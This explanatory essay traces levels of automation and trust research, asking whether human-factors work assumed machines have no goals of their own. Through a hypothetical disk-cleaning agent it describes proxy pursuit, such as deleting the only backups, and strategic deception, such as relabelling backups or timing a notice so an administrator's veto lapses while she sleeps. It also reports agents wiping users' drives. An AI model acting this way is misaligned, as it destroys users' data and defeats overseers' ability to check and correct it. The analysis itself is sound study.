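# Levels of automation and machines with objectives of their own

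## What is a level of automation?

Automation gives a machine some of the work that a person would otherwise do, but rarely all of it. An autopilot holds a heading that a pilot chose, and a spam filter sorts mail that the user can still retrieve from the junk folder. A level of automation is a step on a scale of how a person and a machine divide a decision or an action between them. The best-known scale has ten steps and comes from human-factors engineering, the study of how people and equipment work together. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for remotely controlled underwater machines and presented it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

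According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank created the scale because people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but the book says Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to.

Even so, people still refer to the undersea scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, begins its history of autonomy levels with that scale, then covers the levels of driving automation on which regulation and industry practice for cars are now based.

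### Supervising a machine under water

A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm with sensors and motors that a person controls from a distance. In the 1970s there was a lot of work for such machines on the seabed, where divers were near the limits of safe depth. Many of the jobs were different every time, which ruled out fixed automation, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do them alone. Murky water and signal delay also made it hard to steer an arm by hand from the surface. The compromise was to add a modest computer and let the operator hand over parts of the job to it.

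A system called SUPERMAN, then under construction in the same MIT laboratory, illustrates this. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator pressed buttons to put together a short program in which the arm gripped the nut, turned its hand half a circle and pulled back a little. If the resistance to the pull exceeded a set threshold, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could stop the arm at any point with a button, or take over by pulling on the control stick.

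Engineers call it supervisory control when a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. The name comes from an analogy with office life, which Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) spell out in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a National Research Council workshop. A manager gives general directives, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise what happened for the manager. Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into a five-step cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience to plan better. Their simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

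In more complicated systems, the supervisor cannot keep up with everything, and sees and acts only through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore wanted the computer to pick out the information relevant to a decision, raise an alert when something needed attention and suggest possible courses of action. These tasks give the computer a lot of influence for a subordinate, even if the supervisor sets its goals, as with the robot that Sheridan (2020) describes in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*.

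### The ten levels

Later writers mostly know the scale in the wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Paraphrased, and counted from the least automation to the most, the steps are these:

1. The machine gives no help. The person makes every decision and carries it out.
2. The machine lays out the full set of options.
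3. The machine cuts the options down to a few.
4. The machine recommends one.
5. The machine recommends one and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The machine allows the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. The machine acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The machine acts, and tells the person if asked.
9. The machine acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
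10. The machine decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Now suppose a server's disk is almost full, and an administrator asks a language-model agent to free some space. A language-model agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools over many steps. (*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that could send email, manage files and run commands, uses nearly the same definition.) The disk contains old log files, a cache of downloaded packages and a large folder named "exports" that nobody has opened for months.

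| Level | Who proposes | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The administrator, who searches the disk herself | The administrator, who also deletes the files | Nobody needs telling |
| 3 | The agent, with a shortlist: logs, cache or exports | The administrator, who picks from the list | The administrator sees the shortlist |
| 5 | The agent: "delete the exports folder" | The administrator; the agent deletes only after a yes | The administrator, before the deletion |
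| 6 | The agent, with the same proposal | The agent, unless the administrator objects within ten minutes | The administrator, before the deletion |
| 7 | The agent, with no proposal put to anyone | The agent | The administrator, always, after the deletion |
| 9 | The agent | The agent | The administrator, if the agent chooses to report |
| 10 | The agent | The agent | Nobody |

The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small but probably matters most. If the administrator is at lunch, the folder survives at level 5 but is deleted at level 6, where her silence counts as approval. From level 7 upwards, she has no say before the act, and the levels differ only in how much she finds out and on whose initiative. The single scale therefore combines two things, authority over the action and information about it.

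The steps in the table don't depend on how capable the agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. It replaces the ten steps with five named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action still has low autonomy, and a rather poor one can run unattended if the job is simple enough.

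In commercial products, the level of automation is often just a setting. When the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, its programming agent, Claude Code, required users to approve each action by default, which is level 5. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed, which looks like Sheridan and Hennessy's "monitor" and "intervene". Anthropic later changed the default. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, from August 14, new sessions on most plans start in a mode that uses automatic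 screening instead of constantly asking for approval.

The main refinement in the 2000 paper was to let different parts of a system's work have different levels of automation. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action), each of which can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The disk agent might have high automation in the first two stages, where it measures every folder and forecasts when the disk will fill up without being asked, but low automation in the last two, where it only recommends what to delete and leaves the deleting to the administrator. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that designers compare such combinations first by how each affects the human operator's performance, and then by criteria such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences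 of a bad decision or action would be.

### What a level leaves unstated

A level specifies who has the right to propose an action, who may approve or veto it, and who must be told about it. These rights are formal authority. Effective authority, the actual influence over what happens, can be much smaller. In a test that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers answered permission prompts, one of which had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it.

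A level does not specify what the machine is trying to achieve. The table would be the same for an agent that wanted a healthy server and for one that wanted an empty disk. Here, a system's objective, or what it "wants", is the outcome that best explains and predicts its choices, with no claim about consciousness. Similarly, when *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent as "believing" something, it refers only to observable behaviour and the agent's own reports.

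By this test, we hardly need to attribute an objective to the nut program, because its list of commands already predicts everything the arm will do. But suppose the disk agent deletes old logs, moves on to the package cache when the logs run out, and starts compressing files when it finds it lacks permission to delete more. No fixed list of commands would have predicted that sequence, but the objective "more free space" predicts it, and also roughly what the agent will try next.

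Once a system has an objective in this sense, it can do damage even when every part of it works. This can happen through misread intent, where the system acts competently on a wrong interpretation of what the person wanted. The administrator says "clear out the old exports", meaning last year's files, and the agent removes the entire folder, including the file that the payroll system reads every night. Something similar may have happened to a developer who asked Google's Antigravity, another programming agent, to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of a whole drive. In *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized*, TechRadar attributed the loss to misinterpretation.

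Such cases are easy to misjudge from the outside, though. In August 2026 a developer lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work, while Claude was testing a clean-up script that he had asked for. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, blamed a "variable collision", a clash between names inside the program. If that is right, the agent understood the request well enough, but the script had a fault, which is the failure of a sensor, component or program to do what its designer specified. A fault and a misreading of intent can do the same harm, but they need different remedies, because debugging a script does not correct an agent that has misunderstood the job. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized part of this in 1984, when they wrote that an assisting computer must have a model of its operator's decision style and preferences. An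 agent misreads intent when that model is wrong.

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in that a system pursues in place of the intended goal. The administrator wants a server that keeps running and keeps its data, but the agent can measure the percentage of free space. The quickest way to raise that percentage may be to delete the only backups, because they are the biggest files on the disk. The nut program also relied on a stand-in. It took low resistance to mean that the nut was off, and would presumably have done the same if the jaws had slipped. But it didn't search for ways to lower the resistance. An agent that does search will sooner or later find ways to improve the measurement without achieving the intended goal.

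Strategic behaviour is action chosen partly for its predicted effect on what other parties believe or do. Suppose the agent's records show that the administrator rejects anything labelled "backup" and never reads messages at three in the morning. The agent acts strategically if it renames the backup folder "temporary files" before asking, because she is more likely to approve the request under that name. It also acts strategically if it sends its notice at three so that the ten minutes for a veto run out while she is asleep.

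That last agent complied fully with level 6. It gave notice and waited, and nobody objected. The agents that misread the request or pursued the free-space figure could have done the same, and so could an agent that deleted exactly the right files. The scale gives all four the same number. This is not necessarily a defect, since a description of who may stop a machine need not also cover the machine's objective. In the undersea case, the operator had written the program and so knew the objective. With a language-model agent, the administrator writes a sentence and the agent works out the rest. Did the researchers who built these models really assume that the machine was a tool without goals? What do their levels miss when a machine misreads a request, pursues a proxy or acts strategically? How useful is a person's right to approve or veto when nobody can be sure what the machine is trying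 to achieve?

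## Did human-factors researchers assume that automation has no goals?

Human-factors researchers often wrote about goals, so they did not literally assume that automation has none. It is fairer to say that they took the machine's goal for granted. They assumed that someone chose the goal and that it reached the machine unchanged, then studied how well the machine and its operator worked towards it. Under that assumption, there is no reason to ask what the machine is trying to achieve, because its goal is in the specification.

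The field's best-known models rest on the assumption that automation has no goals, and one account of trust in automation states it outright. But other researchers in or close to the field did not share it, and Sheridan, who helped write the ten-level scale, eventually moved away from the assumption.

### Goals that come from the supervisor

Sheridan's essay on forty-five years of man-machine systems (1940 to 1985) is a good test of this question because he discusses goals at some length. The essay comes from a 1988 conference in Venice, though the journal issue it appears in is dated 2020. Sheridan describes a "telerobot", a machine that works under supervisory control from a distance. The supervisor specifies its goals and constraints, and the telerobot does the job with its own sensors and memory, using decision criteria that also come from outside. Sheridan calls it a "slave" (the quotation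 marks are his) to the person in charge of it.

He also explains that such a goal is typically a set of if-then rules, under which the machine takes one action if its sensors show a certain pattern and another if they don't. The rules cover what to do in each case the supervisor has thought of, but not why. The program that took a nut off a bolt worked much like this. Engineers were right to think that a machine of that kind had no objective to worry about beyond what the supervisor had typed in.

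But Sheridan also saw a difficulty. As machines took over sensing and acting, people would be left with planning, setting goals and teaching the robot. Earlier analysts had been "happy to assume system goals as given" and had measured performance against them. They could no longer do so once setting goals became the human's main job, because they now had to analyse how goals were set. Artificial intelligence researchers were already working on automating planning too. Sheridan thought the last human role might be deciding what is good and what isn't, and added that nobody he knew claimed a computer could do that.

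A computer that gives advice has to do a little of it, though. It can't recommend an option without some way of ranking the options, so Sheridan says that decision aids need a utility function. This is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Suppose the disk agent from the earlier example can either delete old logs, which frees 20 GB at no risk, or delete the exports folder, which frees 200 GB but carries a 5% chance that somebody still needs the files. A simple utility function would be

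U = g − pL

where g is the space freed in gigabytes, p is the probability of losing something important, and L is how bad that loss would be, expressed in gigabytes of free space. The logs score 20 and the exports folder scores 200 − 0.05L. The agent should therefore recommend the exports folder if L is below 3,600, and the logs if L is above it. The administrator has never told anyone what L is, and would probably struggle to name a figure if the agent asked her.

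Sheridan expected this trouble. He writes that it is "difficult or impossible" to get supervisors to say precisely what their criteria are, and notes that psychologists who study decisions had cast doubt on classical utility theory as a way of finding out. The supervisor therefore can't supply the utility function the machine needs, so it must come from somewhere else, such as a designer's guess or a quantity that is easy to measure.

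That is most of the argument for worrying about a machine's objective, and Sheridan had it in 1988. But he treats the missing criteria as an obstacle for engineers, who can't build or evaluate a decision aid properly without them, and doesn't consider a robot that works competently towards the wrong goal. He does worry that operators may not understand what a robot is "thinking", meaning what it plans to do next. He lists this among the ways robots might alienate workers, between the loss of skills and a feeling of inferiority to the machine, and the harm he has in mind is that the operator will be mystified and anxious.

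The essay ends with a six-step scale similar to the ten-level one. At the second step, the computer proposes one action "as the best". At the fifth, the robot acts and reports to the human "if it decides he should be told". The scale gives no standard for judging which action is best or when the human should be told. The longer scale also gives no standard for level 9, where the machine decides whether to tell the person, or for level 10, where it decides everything. A disk agent at level 9 might not report a deletion because the files were trivial, because the administrator had asked not to be disturbed at weekends, or because she would have reversed the deletion if she had known. All three policies count as level 9, although the first two are considerate and the third is alarming.

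One could reply that the supervisor sets the goals and so presumably also sets the standard for reporting. This is a good reply if the standard is a rule such as "report any deletion over 10 GB", but much weaker if the machine has to judge what the supervisor would want to know, because that depends on the same criteria that Sheridan says the supervisor can't put into words.

### What counted as a failure

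The question of how to divide work between people and machines is older than the scale. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Fitts and colleagues, who in 1951 listed tasks according to whether people or machines perform them better. A designer who used the list would give each task to whichever side was better at it, assuming that both sides were trying to do the same thing.

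The four-stage model of 2000 is more sophisticated but shares that understanding. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do instead of merely replacing them. Their main criteria therefore concern the operator. They wanted designers to ask how a given level of automation affects her mental workload, her situation awareness (whether she knows what is going on), her complacency (whether she stops checking) and her skills, which may fade if she never uses them. The secondary criteria are reliability, the consequences of bad decisions, and how easily the parts of the system fit together.

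These criteria could catch a machine with the wrong objective, but only up to a point. Its bad decisions would have costs, and they would lower its measured reliability if somebody noticed them. But reliability is the rate at which a machine does what it is supposed to do, so someone has to decide what that is before measuring it. A designer could get good answers on every criterion for the disk agent without ever asking whether its objective was a healthy server or an empty disk.

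The experiments followed the same pattern. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, review many of them and open with accidents that show why researchers were running them. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Researchers tried to reproduce such situations in the laboratory. Typically, a participant ran a simplified version of a real system, such as a pasteurisation plant. When the automation went wrong, the experimenters recorded whether she noticed and how her trust in it changed.

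Thackray and Touchstone (1989) found that people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures. But when Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave participants several jobs at once alongside highly reliable automation, the participants caught a smaller share of the failures. Inexperience or an unrealistically high failure rate could have explained this, but the finding held when the researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Breaks from automation improved detection. In a simulated flight, participants tracked a target and managed fuel while an automated display monitored the engines. After taking over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, they were substantially better at spotting later failures.

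Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation, then had them use automation whose reliability stayed constant. Unexpectedly, the more complacent people caught 53.4% of the failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, though they say this needs further investigation.

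They also report that trust follows a fairly simple law over time. After a fault it falls, and after a repair it recovers, in each case gradually. A first-order differential equation describes this, the simplest version of which is

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

Here T is the operator's trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine's current performance continued, and τ is a time constant that sets how slowly T approaches T*. If performance drops and stays low, trust approaches its new level along an exponential curve. Lee and Moray (1994) used a time-series equation of this kind to account for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on automation, a very good fit for human behaviour.

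The equation works because a pump controller's past performance is good evidence of its future performance. The failures in these studies were either acute, such as a maintenance problem that someone repairs, or chronic, such as a bug that stays in the program. The timing of either kind of fault doesn't depend on whether the operator has relaxed. A machine that behaved well in order to be left alone would also raise T, and the equation would count its eventual misbehaviour as a fault that happened to occur late.

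Lee and Moray (1992) looked beyond performance by having participants rate their trust in a pasteurisation system on separate scales, including one for the system's purpose. Changes in the system's performance mostly affected ratings of its performance, while the presence of a fault mostly affected ratings of its process, meaning how it worked. Participants could therefore report distrust of the system's purpose, but the things that changed during the experiment were how well the plant ran and whether it had a fault.

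This doesn't make the experiments wrong, since researchers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can test whether people notice one. The findings also give some reason for pessimism about machines with objectives of their own. An operator who misses a broken controller while busy with something else is unlikely to notice one that works perfectly towards a slightly different goal.

### How benevolence became purpose

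Lee and See give the most careful statement of the view that automation has no intentions. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a piece of automation, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it because she has no time to switch it on. Trust matters most when people can't directly supervise or fully understand what they depend on, so Lee and See expected it to matter more as automation became more complex.

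They then ask what trust is based on. For trust between people, they use a well-known answer by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who name ability, integrity and benevolence. The administrator might, for example, ask a colleague to free up the disk space. He has ability if he knows how to do it safely. He has integrity if he keeps to principles that she accepts, such as never deleting anything without a backup. He has benevolence if his motives are in line with hers. If he mainly wants to close the ticket before lunch, she might not choose him, even if he is able and principled.

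For automation, Lee and See use a parallel set of terms from Lee and Moray (1992).

| Trust between people | Trust in automation | What the operator needs to know about the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | What it does, and how reliably |
| Integrity | Process | How it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it as they intended |

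The first two rows translate quite well, but the third pairs two different things. Benevolence concerns the motives of whoever is being trusted, whereas purpose, as Lee and See define it, is the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended. If a pilot uses an autopilot for a manoeuvre it was never meant to fly, purpose is lacking, and the mistake is the pilot's. But if the pilot uses the autopilot correctly and it works towards a goal its designers never intended, purpose is not lacking under this definition.

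A defender of the scheme could place this problem in the second row, because an algorithm that maximises the wrong quantity isn't suited to achieving the operator's goals and so fails on process. That seems right, so the scheme can in principle cover wrong objectives. In practice, an operator can only make this judgement if she understands the algorithm. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, points out that it is essentially impossible to understand how the very large neural networks behind "deep learning" arrive at their decisions. Benevolence is the basis of trust that concerns the motives of a colleague whose reasoning we can't inspect, and it is the only basis that was dropped when the scheme was adapted to automation.

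In a section on whether findings about trust in people carry over to machines, Lee and See write that "automation lacks intentionality". They mean that it has no intentions or motives, and so no loyalty, benevolence or values that it could share with its user. They call this a fundamental challenge because these are the most central elements of trust between people. Their solution is that automation is still designed with a purpose and so "embodies the intentionality of the designers".

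Much depends on that last step, which assumes that the designers' intention passes into the machine intact, or at least fails to do so only in ways that count as faults. This is reasonable for a controller that follows written rules. If the rules match what the designers meant, the machine does what they meant, and if not, someone corrects the rules. The assumption is much less safe for a system that works out its task from a user's sentence, as the disk agent does. The designers had never heard of the exports folder, so they had no intention about it that the agent could embody.

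The second difference that Lee and See find is that dealings between people and machines lack the symmetry of dealings between two people. Two people each know that the other is forming an opinion of them, and either may behave well to get something in return. Lee and See's evidence is an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in which participants ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some participants handed it to an automatic controller. Others believed they were handing it to another operator, although it was really the same controller. Those who thought they had a human partner were more likely to delegate if they believed that they themselves came across as untrustworthy. With the automatic controller, how participants thought others saw them made no difference.

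The design isolates the effect of participants' beliefs, because the controller was identical in both conditions. The result is therefore evidence about people. It shows that operators didn't expect a pump controller to have an opinion of them, and they were surely right. It doesn't show that no machine could keep track of its operator and adapt its behaviour to win her approval. When Lee and See say that trust between people and automation lacks symmetry, they are assuming that the machine doesn't behave strategically. That was a safe assumption for the machines they were reviewing, but it doesn't follow for automation in general.

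A diagram in their review illustrates the consequence. It plots an operator's trust against the automation's capability, with a diagonal line for perfect trust, where the two match. Above the line, people trust too much and misuse the automation. Below it, they trust too little and leave useful automation idle. The capability axis is also labelled "trustworthiness", in brackets. Capability and trustworthiness are close to the same thing for an autopilot, but a capable person can be dishonest.

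Lee and See do say that care is needed when applying findings about people to machines, and that users may ascribe motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and starts to speak. They also mention several researchers, including Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), who expected trust to become more important as people came to think of computers as animate software agents rather than inanimate tools. So they knew of this alternative view but didn't include it in their three bases of trust.

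### The literal-minded machine

An older idea in the field counts against the charge. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, best known for *Cybernetics* (1948), warned about what human-factors researchers now call literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is actually in. It takes an action that would be right if the model were correct, so if the model is wrong, the action may be harmful even though the machine's reasoning was sound.

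The disk agent could easily fail in this way. Suppose it treats a folder as abandoned if no user has opened it for six months. The payroll system reads the exports folder every night, but through a service account that the agent's check doesn't cover. The agent would wrongly classify the folder as abandoned and delete it, which is what the administrator wants done with abandoned folders. Human-factors researchers have also used the idea to explain the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which a control program acted on a false sensor reading.

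The danger grows as a machine gets more authority and gives people fewer signals about what it will do. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, use their co-author David Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for automation that fails to give the signals people need to predict its next action. They add that a software system can perform very well in the circumstances its designers had in mind and then fail badly when the context changes. In most cases, they say, a machine's capabilities are relative to fixed tasks and goals. The machine continues to pursue those goals whether or not they still make sense.

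The literal-minded machine in this account acts on its own, pursues a goal, and is dangerous because it persists. However, its mistake is usually about the facts. If someone corrects the agent's model so that it knows about the payroll system, it will leave the folder alone. Correcting the model doesn't work for a proxy objective. If an agent's goal is a high percentage of free space, learning exactly where the large backups are improves its model of the server but makes it more likely to delete them.

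Misread intent is an intermediate case. What the administrator meant by "old exports" is also a fact about the world, and an agent that gets it wrong has a wrong model of her. The idea of the literal-minded machine can therefore extend to misunderstandings of what somebody wanted, and it is probably the best tool traditional human factors has for them. It doesn't cover an agent that understands what she wanted but works towards something else.

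### Autonomy as choosing one's own goals

The word "autonomy" causes a lot of trouble here because researchers use it for at least two properties. Bradshaw and colleagues call them self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness, freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a fair amount by themselves, but a large team of engineers controlled them closely because failure would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

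They advise designers to increase a machine's freedom and competence together and to make sure that people can understand the result. This would prevent many accidents. But it bases the freedom a machine should have on its competence, much as Lee and See's diagram does with trust. A very competent agent with the wrong objective would qualify for a great deal of freedom, unless people happened to discover the problem while trying to understand the agent.

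Bradshaw and colleagues are also among the sharpest critics of levels of automation, but even in 2013 they didn't object that two machines at the same level might be trying to achieve different things. They list seven complaints, including that levels treat different kinds of work as equivalent, don't always form a consistent order, encourage people to think of activity as sequential when much of it happens at once, and ignore teamwork. They come closest to discussing the machine's objective when they say that nobody can automate a function well without understanding the task, the goals and the context, but by "goals" they mean the goals of the work.

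In the same article, however, they report a definition of autonomy from Michael Luck and colleagues, who argue in a book on autonomous software agents that a system is autonomous if it generates its own goals. By this standard, an autopilot that holds a heading isn't autonomous, however little anyone supervises it, because the pilot chose the heading. A disk agent at level 10 isn't autonomous either if it only frees space when told to. But an agent at level 5 that starts looking for other things to tidy, and asks permission each time, has some autonomy in Luck's sense. The definition and the ten-level scale measure different things, so a system can be high on one and low on the other.

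Bradshaw and colleagues are not persuaded by the definition, which they read as equating autonomy with self-sufficiency. They prefer to treat both self-sufficiency and self-directedness as relative to a situation. Their reading seems to fit the definition poorly, because a system could generate its own goals and be unable to achieve any of them, which would make it self-directed but not self-sufficient. They make a stronger point elsewhere in the article, that "full" autonomy is a misleading aim because no machine or person is competent at every task, but this leaves open where a machine's goals come from.

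Human-factors methods took some time to include agents with their own goals, but Baber and colleagues have tried to include them. They simulated four agents finding their way through a maze. In one version, the team's goal is to find the shortest route by which everyone can escape, which is easiest if one agent leads and the others follow. But the agents may also have individual goals. One collects red tokens, which are traps for the other agents, and a detour to pick one up may delay the team. Another tries to pass through as many gates as possible. Freeing a trapped teammate, by contrast, would be altruistic.

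Their account of trust has three parts, like Lee and See's, but the parts are capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity covers the tension between an agent's own goals and its team's, and whether the agent stays within moral, legal and ethical limits. Including integrity restores much of what was lost when purpose replaced benevolence, because it concerns what the agent is pursuing rather than whether people are using it correctly. The account also changes how work is assigned. If the most suitable agent for a task has a low trust rating from its teammates, it may be better to give the task to the next most suitable one. Under the old lists of who does what better, the task would have gone to the most capable candidate.

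The model is at an early stage, and integrity is its least developed part. Baber and colleagues score each role's capability by rating how well it can perform four functions, from 0 ("cannot") to 3 ("can without help"), and adding the ratings. The token collector and an agent with no special role score 9 each, the leader 6 and the gate user 5. They publish no comparable scores for integrity. In an example of how an agent might weigh its aims, they assign 80% to teamwork and 10% each to gates and tokens. The designers chose these weights, so they know exactly how selfish the agent is.

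They also offer three explanations for why an agent would behave selfishly. Designers may have told it to pursue its own goals first, because some work needs only one agent. They may have defined its goals purely by what it can do and forgotten the wider constraints. Or the team may have run into constraints that nobody predicted. All three are plausible, and each attributes the conflict to how someone specified the task. The proposed remedy is to adjust the goals, which assumes that people can see and change them.

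### From slave to player

Sheridan's 2019 paper is the most interesting evidence against the charge, because he helped create the scale. He starts with seven attributes of trust he had proposed earlier, such as reliability, usefulness and understandability. One of them, "explication of intent", means only that the automation shows the user what it will do next. He then argues that as automation becomes more intelligent, trusting it will become more like trusting a person, and adds six attributes from the moral psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Each runs from a good quality to a bad one, for example from care to harm, loyalty to betrayal, or authority to subversion.

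The vocabulary departs from the "slave" of 1988, since nobody speaks of betrayal by a tool. But the definitions remove the moral terms' reference to motives, as Lee and See's account did with benevolence. Loyalty becomes the degree to which the automation remembers its dealings with a user and conforms to that user's style of supervision, and authority becomes the extent to which it performs as requested. An agent that had learned all the administrator's habits would score well on loyalty even if it used what it had learned to get deletions past her.

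Fairness keeps a little more of its original meaning. Sheridan says that the automation should not act against the user's apparent intentions unless the user's safety is at significant risk, and that it should then explain why it deviated. This allows a machine to have a reason to overrule the person in charge, which is very different from only carrying out a supervisor's rules.

Sheridan goes further when he discusses the machine's trust in its user. He suggests that, after enough interaction, automation could model how a particular person tends to behave and estimate what she will do next. It could then offer suggestions or, if it predicted trouble, take away some of her options. He calls taking away options coercive and leaves open whether the machine should give its reasons. His account restores the symmetry that Lee and See had ruled out, because the person and the machine each assess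 the other and act on that assessment.

In the end, Sheridan models the user and the machine as players in a game, where every combination of choices brings each of them benefits and losses. He considers the possibility of a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each scores more by cheating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Sheridan says one would hope that designers can keep future computers out of such a situation.

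Sheridan presents all this as a concept, without data, and it should be weighed accordingly. But a player in a game needs payoffs, and a machine whose payoffs can reward cheating its user has a different objective from the user's. He doesn't explain where the machine's payoffs would come from. In 1988 he had seen that decision aids need a utility function and that supervisors can't supply one, and it would have been natural to connect that point to this one.

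Peter Hancock, another human-factors researcher, has been much more alarmed. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he describes increasingly independent systems whose contact with human controllers is becoming weaker and more remote. He wants designers and society to impose constraints on these systems that favour humans, but he is not optimistic about how society will respond. He made the same case on a panel that Brill, Bliss and colleagues held on the ethics and legal liability of building such systems. Kieslich (2021), in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, summarises a later paper by Hancock, *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions*, in which machines become truly independent agents in the near future, bringing great promise and threats that may be existential. Others in the field have also looked at advanced AI, as the title of McLean,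 King and colleagues (2024), *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, shows.

Hancock's demand for constraints that favour humans suggests he didn't think that automation simply embodied its designers' intentions. Still, a machine can be independent of a controller without having an objective of its own. A crew no longer controls a torpedo after launching it, for example, but nobody thinks the torpedo has its own goals. Warnings about independence are evidence that people in the field took the danger seriously, but they don't by themselves add anything to the models that designers use.

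### Where the assumption holds

The charge is therefore about right for the standard models but wrong for the field as a whole. It fits Lee and See best, because they explicitly say that automation has no intentions and then base a definition on that claim. The 2000 model and the experiments on missed failures rest on the milder assumption that someone has settled the goal before the work begins. The ten-level scale needs the fewest assumptions, since one could use it for a machine with any objective, provided one asked about the objective separately, as Sheridan's supervisor was supposed to do.

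Research on software agents never assumed that automation has no goals, and by 2019 Sheridan no longer did either. In most of these alternatives, someone knows the machine's goals. Baber and colleagues wrote their agents' selfish goals into the simulation, and a game theorist can analyse Sheridan's game only after filling in the payoffs for both players. An administrator who has just installed a disk agent has no such list of goals or payoffs, and has to rely on its behaviour so far and whatever it chooses to tell her.

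## How does pursuing the wrong objective differ from a fault?

An administrator who sees only an agent's behaviour can usually tell that something went wrong, but often cannot tell what. For example, if she finds that the disk agent has deleted the exports folder and that the payroll run has failed, there are at least five possible explanations.

The cause may be a component fault, such as a bug in the delete tool that cuts off the end of long folder names, so that an instruction to remove "exports/2019" removed all of "exports". Every part may have worked, but the agent thought the folder was abandoned because it couldn't see that the payroll system used it every night. In that case it would have acted correctly on a wrong picture of the world, like the literal-minded machines Wiener warned about. It may have misread her intent, taking "the old exports" to mean the whole folder. It may have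 known what she meant and that payroll used the folder, but pursued a proxy objective, the percentage of free space, which doesn't fall when payroll fails. Or it may have behaved strategically, waiting until three in the morning because she would have objected at any other time.

| Case | What is wrong | Is competence intact? | Does more capability help? | Are failures independent of human checking? |
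|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A sensor, part or program doesn't do what its designer specified | Not in the part that failed | Usually, since the system can detect and work around more faults | Usually, unless one cause disables both the machine and the check |
| Wrong picture of the world | The facts the system acts on | Yes | Better perception helps, but more power to act makes the same error costlier | Often not, because the person may depend on the same bad information |
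| Misread intent | The system's interpretation of the request | Yes | Mostly, if it brings a better understanding of people | Usually, though a vague request can mislead a reviewer too |
| Proxy objective | What the system pursues | Yes | Often it harms, since the system finds more ways to raise the measure | Often not, because reviewers tend to watch the same measure |
| Strategic behaviour | The system picks actions for their effect on people, which can defeat a check | Yes | It harms if the objective is wrong, since the system predicts people better | No, because the system's predictions about checking shape what it does |

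One incident can belong to several rows. Strategic behaviour usually accompanies another problem, because an agent needs a reason to get around the administrator. For example, an agent that has misread her request might hide a deletion from her in order to do what it thinks she wants.

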